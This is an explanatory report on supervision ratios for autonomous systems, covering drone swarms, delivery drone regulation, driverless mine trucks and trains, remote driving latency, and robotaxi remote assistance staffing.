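On 16 November the team wanted to show important visitors as many vehicles as possible at once. The commander would normally have left blocked vehicles to get moving on their own, but this time stepped in early, which added extra commands just when the most vehicles were setting off.

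The longest period of overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get 30 simulated vehicles to respond. Later in the same shift, after the system was working again, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks and the scores mostly stayed in the normal range, so the number of vehicles was evidently not what made the work hard.

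Both commanders said that picking individual vehicles was a heavy burden. During some shifts, they had to choose vehicles one by one because the software might send out real drones when the commander wanted only simulated ones, which could have endangered people working in the launch area. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, the effort went from O(1) to O(n), and the swarm was far too large for one person to command that way. One commander also said "We were flying blind" about a time when position reports were at least half a minute late.

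### How far the result for 100 robots reaches

On 16 November the team had 91 real vehicles ready, and 74 of them set off in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. With 30 simulated vehicles added later, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. This total counts vehicles used at some point, not vehicles active at the same time. The largest shift, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders, who deployed 110 between them.

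The workload scores are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That average hides any peaks, and one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed on every shift, so the researchers replaced most of its readings with random values around the average. Stress can also make the scores too high, because it raises heart rate, which the model can misclassify as physical work. The commander reported the highest possible stress shortly before the visitors' shift, so some of that overload may have been nerves.

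Both commanders were experts who had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017, so their results don't show what a newly trained soldier could do. The ratio of one to 100 also leaves out the people who swapped batteries, watched for danger and ran the computer that passed on commands. The trial didn't include a smaller swarm for comparison, so it is unclear how much the last 50 robots contributed.

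The benefit of adding a second commander was less clear than the zero in the table suggests. The commander whose workload the researchers measured found the shared shift easier, but the other found it harder because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing near the boundary between their areas.

### Rules for delivery drones

Adams thinks drone delivery makes business sense only on a large scale, with one person responsible for many aircraft, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. Delivery drones have to fly beyond the visual line of sight, too far away for anyone on the ground to watch them directly. American companies have needed individual approval for this from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each approval depends on the company's own aircraft, routes and procedures, so a ratio of drones to pilots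 the FAA accepts for one company does not automatically apply to another.

By the end of 2025 the FAA had certified only seven drone operators under Part 135, its rules for charter airlines and similar carriers, according to the agency's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules to replace the case-by-case approvals. As AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains, a new Part 108 would cover the flights and a new Part 146 the outside companies that provide support services for them.

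Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation and for staff training, while a flight coordinator would oversee the flights. The supervisor would qualify through training or experience and would not need a particular FAA certificate, according to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists limits on flight coordinators among the proposed staffing rules. Because a supervisor could be responsible for the whole fleet, the number of drones per flight coordinator is the figure to compare with the number per pilot.

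The FAA had not published the final rule as of 3 December 2026. It had sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July, and Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the rule's contents were not public when the review began. They may differ from the proposal.

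Much of the argument over the proposal has been about right of way. Many aircraft with people aboard broadcast their position by radio, which lets a drone's software avoid them. Under the proposal, aircraft that do not broadcast would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in certain busy airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026, and Ryan reports that a government audit then found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

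Who has to give way affects how many drones one person can supervise, as well as safety. If a flight coordinator has to look out for aircraft that the drones cannot detect, the coordinator must go back to watching continuously and can cover only a few drones. If the other pilot has to yield, the coordinator has less to do, but that pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time.

### Why one person might cover many deliveries

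A delivery is more predictable than a military patrol because the drone flies from a known base to a known address and isn't diverted on the way to follow a moving truck. If the drone uses a fixed corridor, the company can check the route once for masts and power lines and then reuse it for thousands of flights, so a pilot doesn't have to plan each one.

Software also has to keep the drones apart. Ten drones make 45 pairs that could collide, and 50 make 1,225, so the work of separating them by hand would grow faster than the number of drones, which is the O(>n) problem. Companies could provide separation software as a service under Part 146. The OFFSET team reduced the problem by planning separate regions for its drones, but many still blocked one another at launch because they all left from the same small area. A delivery company can avoid some of that by spreading out its bases and staggering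 take-off times.

With routes and separation automated, the average workload can be very low. Suppose 50 drones make three flights an hour each, and one flight in 100 needs two minutes of a person's time. That comes to three minutes of work an hour. At that rate, one coordinator could cover several hundred drones. The boredom experiments suggest that a coordinator with only three minutes of work an hour would become less attentive.

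A robotaxi can often stop and wait for help, but a drone waiting in the air uses up its battery. The small drones in the OFFSET trials could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. If a thunderstorm means that all 50 delivery drones need a new landing place, and each decision takes two minutes, the coordinator needs 100 minutes. If the drones have 20 minutes of battery left, the coordinator can decide for only ten of them, and the other 40 would have to land without a decision.

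The company therefore has to make most of those decisions before take-off. Each drone needs a landing place or a route home that it can use without help if it loses contact or the weather turns, and the software has to prevent the drones from all arriving at the same pad together. The coordinator can then send the whole fleet down with one command. If two drones find their landing places blocked, the coordinator can deal with both in four minutes, before their batteries run out, but twenty would take forty minutes, which is longer than the batteries would last. The number of delivery drones one person can safely supervise thus depends on how many could still need help after the automatic landing plan has started, and on how long they can stay in the air.

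## Mines run from distant control rooms

A driverless mine truck, unlike a delivery drone, can stop and wait until someone is free to deal with it. These trucks haul up to 300 tonnes of ore or waste rock around open-pit mines, on dirt roads that the mining company builds and controls.

Rio Tinto runs its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km to the south. The centre dates from 2010, according to slides from Rio Tinto (2014). In 2019 the company expected to have about 130 driverless trucks by the end of the year, or 30% of its fleet, according to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* later reported more than 360, or about 84% of the fleet, across 17 mines, and about one controller at the centre for every 25 driverless trucks.

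That figure probably counts controllers on duty. A controller interviewed for Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), gave the same average, as quoted in Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023). At 25 trucks each, Rio Tinto would need 14 or 15 controllers on duty at any moment. Staffing one position around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the company would have to employ about 60 controllers, or one for every six trucks.

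### Who does the drivers' work

A truck driver does more than drive. If the crusher breaks down, the driver radios to ask where to dump the load, and if the road is wet, the driver slows down. Automation divides this work among several people.

The controller watches the fleet, deals with trucks that have stopped, and answers the radio. Some mines call this person the dispatcher, a title from when the job was to direct trucks with drivers. Software now assigns trucks to excavators, though the controller can change the assignments. A second person in the control room, the builder, updates the digital map as the mine changes shape and takes some of the radio calls. In Pascoe's thesis, one controller and one builder handled the 25 trucks, or 12.5 trucks for each person in the control room.

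In the pit, field staff check that the map matches the ground and drive trucks that cannot continue by themselves. Excavator operators now also use the bucket to mark where a truck should stop for loading, and press a button to let it in (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022). *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 workers at one mine, where the tasks left for people included building the map, calling in trucks, and clearing objects that the trucks had detected.

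Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, studied seven control rooms at four Australian companies over six years. Chirgwin listed 232 tasks involved in running a fleet, excluding those of machine operators and field builders. The controller had some part in 122 of these tasks and was responsible for carrying out 52, while no other role was responsible for more than 17. Mines with driverless trucks had more control room staff than mines with drivers.

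A driverless fleet can need far more staff than the controllers who supervise it. The mining company BHP planned to convert all 41 haul trucks at its South Flank mine by September 2023, along with about 180 other pieces of equipment, and to create up to 60 jobs to keep the pits running, according to S&P Global. At Rio Tinto's ratio, 41 trucks would need only two controllers on duty. If all 60 jobs are shift jobs, about 14 of those people are at work at any time, or one for every three trucks. Some of them presumably maintain equipment instead of supervising it, so three is not the number of trucks each controller supervises.

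### Why a controller can cover 25 trucks

At Greater Nammuldi, a group of three Rio Tinto mines with more than 50 driverless trucks, a gate closes off the area where the trucks work. Anyone driving in needs a vehicle with precise GPS, and must log on to the system and wait for a controller to confirm by radio that the vehicle is visible. The system then puts a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and trucks slow down or stop when they get close to it. A screen in the vehicle shows the route each truck is about to take. The software therefore has information about nearly all the traffic, which a robotaxi's software never has.

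A truck also stops if it detects an obstacle, loses the network, or reaches an unsurveyed area. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz consider this the truck's main advantage over a self-driving car that hands control back to a driver who may not be ready. A stopped truck costs the company money and may hold up the trucks behind it, but it doesn't block an ambulance, so most problems can wait in a queue.

Like the controller, people who operate other machines in the pit can stop the trucks. They carry an emergency button that stops every driverless truck within several hundred metres, so they can react to a danger they see without first contacting someone in Perth.

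Other mining machines need much more attention. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in four countries and reported these spans:

| Machine | Machines per person | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | About 25 | Deals with stops, route changes and calls |
| Bulldozer | Up to 4 | Drives the first push of each job remotely |
| Blast-hole drill | 3 at one workstation | Takes over with copies of the cab controls |
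| Underground loader | 3 | Fills every bucket remotely |

An underground loader drives to the dump and back by itself, but the operator has to fill its bucket on every trip. In the fan-out formula, it has a short neglect time and a long interaction time. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, one person could run four loaders, but crews found that too tiring and settled on three. Some crews assigned each operator three specific loaders, while others shared all the loaders among the three operators on shift.

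Whether machines stop themselves when something may be wrong matters as much as how many one person supervises. In 2019, a trainee at a coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-automatic bulldozers and trying to find a fault in one of them. Another bulldozer reversed into an excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways and kept hitting it while driving towards a programmed position. The bulldozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, after it lost traction and its control system faulted. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The trainee's display showed camera views of that bulldozer, but only in a small panel at the side. Three machines were too many for one person here because the bulldozer relied on someone watching it.

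Driverless trucks seem to have made mines safer. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, cite a fall of more than 90% in the rate of haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine over the four years in which it introduced them. But this compares driverless trucks with driven ones, so it doesn't show how safety differs between 15, 25 and 40 trucks per controller.

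### What fills a controller's shift

Controllers told Chirgwin that they had expected automation to make their work easier, but it had made it harder. In a mine with 40 drivers, each can sort out small problems alone, but when the trucks are driverless, many of those problems go to one desk. Chirgwin saw controllers acting every few minutes, often on several things at once. A controller who had to act every three minutes, and took two minutes each time, would be busy 67% of the time, just under the 70% at which drone operators' performance began to fall. If each action took 30 seconds longer, the figure would be 83%.

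Much of this work comes from people rather than trucks. Everyone who wants to enter the driverless area calls the control room, and these calls interrupt map building, which requires long periods of concentration. Field staff can't see whether the controller is busy. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller receive a second radio call while still working through menus to carry out the first request. The controller complained that the callers didn't listen to each other, and then had to ask the second caller to repeat the message.

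The number of trucks therefore doesn't fully measure a controller's workload. South Flank has more than four other pieces of equipment for every haul truck. If most of them have someone aboard, a controller with 25 trucks could also be handling about 100 other machines. Some companies also have one controller manage both driverless trucks and trucks with drivers, which Chirgwin found added to the workload.

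At Northparkes, the loader system originally made operators acknowledge many fault alarms that only an engineer needed. Operators got so used to this that at least one failed to react to a critical error. The designers then cut the number of alarms. Truck controllers can also lose time when the software's choices are hard to understand. A truck may take the longest road to the crusher because repeated stops have made the direct one slower on average, but the controller sees only the detour and may look for a fault.

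Accounts differ on whether the work is constant. The controller in Pascoe's thesis called it "relentless", whereas Pascoe, McGough and Jansz describe long quiet periods followed by sudden, difficult problems, such as a network failure, a sliding truck and a breakdown all at once. Both may be right, since some mines give their controllers more additional jobs than others. Chirgwin found that controllers had to write reports by hand on events that the system had already recorded. Removing such tasks might do as much to prevent overload as giving each controller fewer trucks.

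Staff shortages also increase the number of trucks each controller supervises. Chirgwin often saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, because nobody could replace them. When a controller did take a break, a supervisor or the other controllers covered the trucks. If three controllers have 25 trucks each and one goes to lunch, the other two have 37 or 38 each. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a cycle in which high workloads lead to burnout, people leave, and those who remain have even more to do. Chirgwin's evidence comes from observation and informal interviews. Chirgwin had worked both as a controller and for a supplier of the technology, which gave the study unusual access but also, as Chirgwin acknowledges, created a risk of bias.

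### What a controller cannot see from Perth

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents that Western Australia's mine safety regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 incidents, the largest group, a human-driven vehicle entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten other incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads.

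In one of the collisions, in August 2014, a controller sent a truck around a loop to line up under an excavator. The loop was in the control system, but the mine had not marked the intersection on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know where the truck was going, and the truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The controller's instruction was consistent with the map in the control system, so catching the error required someone to compare that map with the road.

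The regulator's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, warns that combining driverless and staffed machines can bring risks beyond those of ordinary mining. Inspectors can refer to the code when they order a mine to make improvements or stop work, according to WorkSafe WA (2025).

Wet roads are hard to manage from a distance for a similar reason. A driver who knows a clay ramp gets slippery slows down in the rain. The driverless trucks that Pascoe, McGough and Jansz describe keep no record of where they have slid, so they can slide on the same stretch again. The controller can slow them all down, but only after someone in the pit reports that the road is slippery. Because rain affects many trucks at once, that report has to come early.

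### Getting stopped trucks moving again

When the network fails, every truck that depends on it stops, so a controller can go from no stopped trucks to 25 in a moment. On a public road, that many stopped vehicles could block a whole district, but in a mine the stop itself is usually harmless. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz point out that problems tend to start when the trucks move again.

At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left the cab during a loss of communications. The connection came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and a truck waiting to load reversed into the excavator, Mining Monthly reported. In February 2019, a truck in Western Australia stopped while reversing because it lost its connection. When the connection returned, the truck detected another truck parked behind it and initially stayed where it was, but then reversed into the parked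 truck.

In December 2019, two trucks lost communication and a mine sent two people to move them manually. Both trucks drove forward as the people boarded. One person was already entering the cab and braked, and the other stepped out of the way. The trucks had stopped only temporarily, partly because of the virtual bubbles around nearby vehicles. When people switched off those vehicles' systems, the bubbles disappeared and the trucks were free to move. The regulator noted that earlier network problems might have made the workers less alert to the danger.

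Recovery can also go wrong after the person is safely in the cab. In October 2018, a worker started a stopped truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The first truck's system had not yet started broadcasting its position, and the driver had no warning of this.

Even a simple stop may need both a controller and someone on site. When a truck reversing to tip its load detects an object, the object may be the bank of earth that keeps trucks from going over the edge. In that case, the map has the tipping point in the wrong place. If the controller clears the object without having it checked, the truck will try again to reach a point beyond the bank. Trucks have reversed over the edges of waste dumps after someone cleared them to proceed. The safe response is to send someone to look and then correct the map, which takes much longer than clearing an alert.

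So after a large stop, the number of field staff may matter more than the number of controllers. If five of 25 trucks need a visit and each visit takes 20 minutes, one field worker needs an hour and 40 minutes to get all five going, however many controllers are on shift. A second field worker would cut that to an hour.

### Driverless ore trains

Rio Tinto also runs trains without drivers from the Perth centre. The first ran on 10 July 2018, and by February 2019 the company was running 51 of its 57 trainsets unattended, according to Railway Gazette. Rio Tinto says that first train carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore over 280 km, and that the system became fully operational in June 2019. The company reported at the time that the network had more than 1,700 km of track and served 16 mines, and that an average round trip covered about 800 km and took 40 hours.

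Staff in Perth set each train's route, and then computers on board and in the control centre take over, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. If all 51 trains were always in use, one would start a new round trip about every 47 minutes, so starting them would take staff little time. Rio Tinto says the trains also respond automatically to speed restrictions and alarms. The company does not seem to have published how many people watch the trains, so the number each person supervises is unknown. Even if it were known, it would be hard to compare with the number of trucks each person supervises, because one of these trains carries as much ore as 93 trucks.

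The railway is less closed off from the public than the mines. Its trains are about 2.4 km long and go through 42 public level crossings, and the centre monitors cameras on the locomotives. Breakdowns are also harder to reach. A train that fails halfway along an average route is about 200 km by rail from both the mine and the port, so it may block the line for hours unless a repair crew is based nearby.

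In May 2024, a driverless train ran into the back of a broken-down train, the BBC reported. Workers repairing the front of the broken-down train got away before the collision. A mine truck can often drive around a stopped one, but a train cannot, so a stopped train is safe only if the system holds back the one behind it.

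## Remote driving, remote assistance and delay

Mines use remote driving for some bulldozer work and remote assistance for haul trucks. Companies that run driverless cars can also use either method, but their cars may block a public road while they wait for help.

### From answering a question to taking control

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven American companies what their remote staff may do. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox told him that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The table gives examples from the companies' letters, starting with the companies that leave most to the vehicle.

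| Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|
| Answering a question | Waymo's staff check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning |
| Approving a manoeuvre | A May Mobility car proposes a move outside its pre-approved behaviour |
| Suggesting a path | Motional's staff propose two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area |
| Nudging | Tesla's staff order a car to move a short way forwards or backwards |
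| Remote driving | Tesla's staff control the car directly at up to 10 mph |

A nudge is hard to classify. By Shi and colleagues' test, it counts as assistance only if the command goes through the car's planning software. Waymo has developed a similar tool for a car stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can move the car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

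Tesla's staff can take control remotely only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after everything else has failed. Tesla argues that without this option, a car stuck in a bad place would have to wait for field staff or emergency responders to move it.

Remote driving takes up much more of a worker's time than remote assistance. Suppose a delivery lorry is blocking a narrow street. A remote assistant looks at the camera images, draws a path around the lorry and is free again after perhaps 15 seconds. The car then waits for a gap in the traffic and follows the path. A remote driver has to wait for the gap, steer past the lorry and return to the lane. This might take 90 seconds, during which the driver can't help another car.

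Better software can also make some kinds of help unnecessary. Motional says getting around unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but about 6% by early 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes. These are shares of the total, so they don't show how much the number of requests fell.

### How the delay builds up

The table traces the delay from when someone steps into the road in front of a remotely driven car until the car starts to brake. The times are invented but plausible.

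| Step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The camera records an image | 20 |
| A computer in the car compresses the video | 30 |
| The network carries it to the driver | 50 |
| The driver's computer decodes and displays it | 50 |
| The driver notices the person and presses the brake pedal | 700 |
| The network carries the command back | 50 |
| The car processes the command and applies the brakes | 100 |
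| Total | 1,000 |

A driver inside the car would also need about 700 milliseconds to react, so driving remotely adds roughly 300 milliseconds. With the same reactions and brakes, a remote driver would therefore stop about 0.8 metres later at 10 km/h and 4.2 metres later at 50 km/h.

The network accounts for only 100 of the extra 300 milliseconds, so network latency alone leaves out most of the delay. The car's own machinery can take even longer. In road tests reported in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the network and steering system together sometimes took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance it travels in 300 milliseconds at 50 km/h.

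Delay also makes steering harder. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further. When both movements take effect, the car turns too sharply, and the driver may overcorrect in the other direction. Driving slowly helps because the car doesn't stray as far before the driver sees the result.

### Tests and crashes

Neumeier and colleagues warned in a 2019 paper that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites that paper, but later tests suggest that no single limit fits every case.

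In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), operators had trouble staying in the lane even at about walking pace. At 1.2 metres per second, the vehicle travelled only 60 centimetres during the 500-millisecond delay, yet an operator on a banked road ended up with a wheel 15 centimetres over the lane border, averaged over three trials. Software that corrected the steering made the errors much smaller. Three trials are few, but the result suggests that a long delay can be unsafe even at low speed if the lane leaves little room for error.

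The effect of delay probably also depends on how much practice people have had with it. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people practised with a mobile robot without any delay, then drove it with six delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes an experiment in which nine licensed drivers first trained with large delays, then did 11 tasks three times each. Professional remote drivers would also get used to the delay, so tests on people who have practised only without it may overstate its effect. But the 2022 experiment excluded runs with an average speed below 18 km/h, so its drivers couldn't make the task easier by driving very slowly, as a remote driver on a quiet street might.

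*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) simulated software that kept a car in its lane using delayed camera images, with no human driver. The software also performed worse as latency increased, so replacing a remote driver with a remote computer would not remove the problem.

Remote drivers on real streets also can't feel the car brake or slide, so they have to notice it on a screen. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car stepped in because of the remote driver's performance. It identified both latency and the lack of physical feedback as problems.

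Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025 an operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026 an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph.

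Latency can hardly explain the Houston crash, because a car moving at 2 mph travels only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla described the stump as hidden, so someone in the car might have missed it too. The risk of remote intervention is hard to judge from Tesla's crash reports. Every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, but the reports include only crashes, and Tesla, like the other companies, doesn't disclose how often its operators intervene.

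### When the delay varies or the connection fails

People cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing, according to earlier research cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). If the delay is always 200 milliseconds, a driver can learn to turn that much earlier. If it varies between 100 and 500 milliseconds, the same steering movement takes effect at different points on the road, up to 2.2 metres apart at 20 km/h. Engineers can even out the delay by holding back images that arrive early, but then the driver always sees an older picture.

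The average delay can be low even when some images arrive very late. At 30 images a second, if one in 1,000 is very late, that happens about every 33 seconds. A remote driver could be in the middle of a turn when it does, while a remote assistant might not notice the delay.

If the connection fails completely, a remotely driven car loses its driver and has to stop by itself, while a car that only receives advice can keep driving. Waymo says its cars can continue until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora says a truck that gets no answer might pull off the freeway. Tesla checks the quality of the connection before it allows direct control.

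Senator Markey's office objects that the companies assume a car can reach safety without help. The concern is reasonable, since a car may have requested help because it couldn't find a way out of the lane. If the connection then fails, the car may have to stay there until field staff arrive.

### Latency and response time at the companies

The companies gave these one-way latencies in their letters and in later correspondence with Senator Markey's office:

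| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 milliseconds (median) | Not stated |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 milliseconds (median) | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not stated |
| Motional, car to worker | 300 milliseconds | Not stated |
| Motional, worker to car | 80 milliseconds | Not stated |
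| Zoox | Not stated | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. The other companies may not all have measured the same steps, so the table does not reliably show whose system is fastest. Motional's latency is probably higher from car to worker than from worker to car, because the car sends video and the worker sends back only a short command.

Waymo and the senator's office disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo points out that its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The office replies that Waymo's centres abroad, in the Philippines, are slower. Both points are consistent with the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds about 8 milliseconds. The Philippines are roughly 12,000 km from the United States, which adds about 60 milliseconds, more than half of the difference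 between Waymo's two figures.

For remote assistance, this difference matters much less than response time. Waymo says it takes "a matter of seconds" on average from a car's request until the advice arrives, including the signal's travel time both ways. If it takes ten seconds, the signal accounts for 0.5 seconds when the worker is in the Philippines and 0.3 seconds when the worker is in the United States. Moving the job to the United States would therefore save 0.2 seconds, while a clearer display might save several seconds by helping the worker understand the scene faster.

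Waymo's average also doesn't show how long the slowest requests take, and a few that take minutes could block a street. But Waymo's cars sometimes ask for advice when they could confidently proceed without it, and the company says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before a worker answers.

Waymo doesn't use remote assistance to avoid collisions, because the car has to brake or swerve by itself. Motional says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they get help, so a few hundred milliseconds make little difference to where they end up. Senator Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. A more serious risk than latency is that the scene changes while the worker is thinking,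 or that the worker makes a mistake.

### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox says its robotaxis would ignore guidance that was based on an outdated picture and conflicted with what was actually there. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo says it checks this ability with every software release, but would not tell the senator how often advice changes what a car does.

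The senator's office answers with a case from Austin, Texas. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

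The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, including one that had been behind the Waymo.

Senator Markey's office asked whether the worker held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the worker an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this worker was in Michigan. Ordinary latency of a fraction of a second also seems an unlikely cause, because the bus was stopped long enough for several vehicles to pass it. A frozen or unclear image could still have misled the worker.

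The case shows a gap in the companies' assurances, because checks that prevent collisions may not prevent a car from breaking a traffic law. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it requests a person's help to determine whether the signals on a bus are active, its software presumably can't determine that reliably, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

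The car had already stopped safely when it sent the request, so a slower answer would have done little harm. Waymo assesses its workers on how quickly they handle requests and whether they answer correctly. It could require a second worker to agree before a car passes what might be a school bus. That would double the staff time for those requests, but they are probably a small share of the total.

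Besides wrong advice, there was a fault in Waymo's software that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping. On 10 December 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update the software. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the vehicles.

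The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incident, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the investigation as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Remote driving in German and British law

Germany has allowed remote assistance for driverless vehicles since 2021. The federal transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) set rules for remote driving in a separate ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). These rules took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

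Under the ordinance, the remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are supposed to. A remote driver who turned to help another car mid-drive would therefore still be responsible for the first. The ordinance uses the term *Fahrtverzug* for the distance in metres that a vehicle travels without the driver's control because of latency. Training must cover what causes latency and how to compensate for it.

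Each vehicle needs a permit and may be driven remotely only in an approved area, and the authorities can require a safety driver on board for a time. Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held a suitable European licence for three years, and be in Germany while they drive. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must employ them. This appears to rule out contractors whose drivers serve several companies' fleets, so a small company couldn't use one to shorten waits by sharing a larger pool of drivers.

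The keeper must also commission independent research on how remote driving affects traffic and the drivers, with a final report after three years. The research could provide better evidence than the small experiments available now.

Britain has been slower to make rules. *RD Analysis of the Issues Paper* (2023), part of an official review of remote driving, discusses a licence for organisations that offer it and a new offence of driving a vehicle beyond line of sight without such a licence. It also considers a ban on driving from abroad and the difficulties crash victims may face in claiming compensation.

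The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a framework for self-driving vehicles, building on a four-year review by the Law Commissions, according to *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*. SHMA's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026) explains that almost all of the framework depends on further regulations. The government asked 125 questions about those regulations in a consultation that ran until March 2026.

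## How many robotaxis each remote worker covers

Companies normally start testing robotaxis with a safety driver behind the wheel, so each car needs at least as many people as an ordinary taxi. California began to allow tests without a driver in April 2018, if each car had a communication link to a remote operator, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test there with a driver, but only six had a permit to test without one. Removing the driver saves labour only if each remote worker covers several cars. Public figures range from 3 to 43 cars per remote worker.

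### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers for every vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. That is fewer workers than a taxi with a driver needs to stay on the road around the clock, which takes about four drivers if each works 40 hours a week.

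Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It also said its cars started a remote session every four to five miles and spent 2% to 4% of their time on the road in these sessions.

The two ratios are compatible because they count different people. For 100 cars, 1.5 workers per vehicle means 150 people. One assistant for every 15 to 20 cars means five to seven assistants on duty at a time, which takes 20 to 30 employees to cover the whole week. The other 120 or so workers presumably did jobs such as charging, cleaning and fetching cars.

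Cruise's figures also suggest that assistants were busy roughly 30% to 80% of the time, if each session occupied one assistant. The low end is for 15 cars per assistant, each needing help 2% of the time, and the high end is for 20 cars, each needing help 4% of the time. The middle of that range is a reasonable workload for an average hour, but it leaves limited room for hours when cars need more help.

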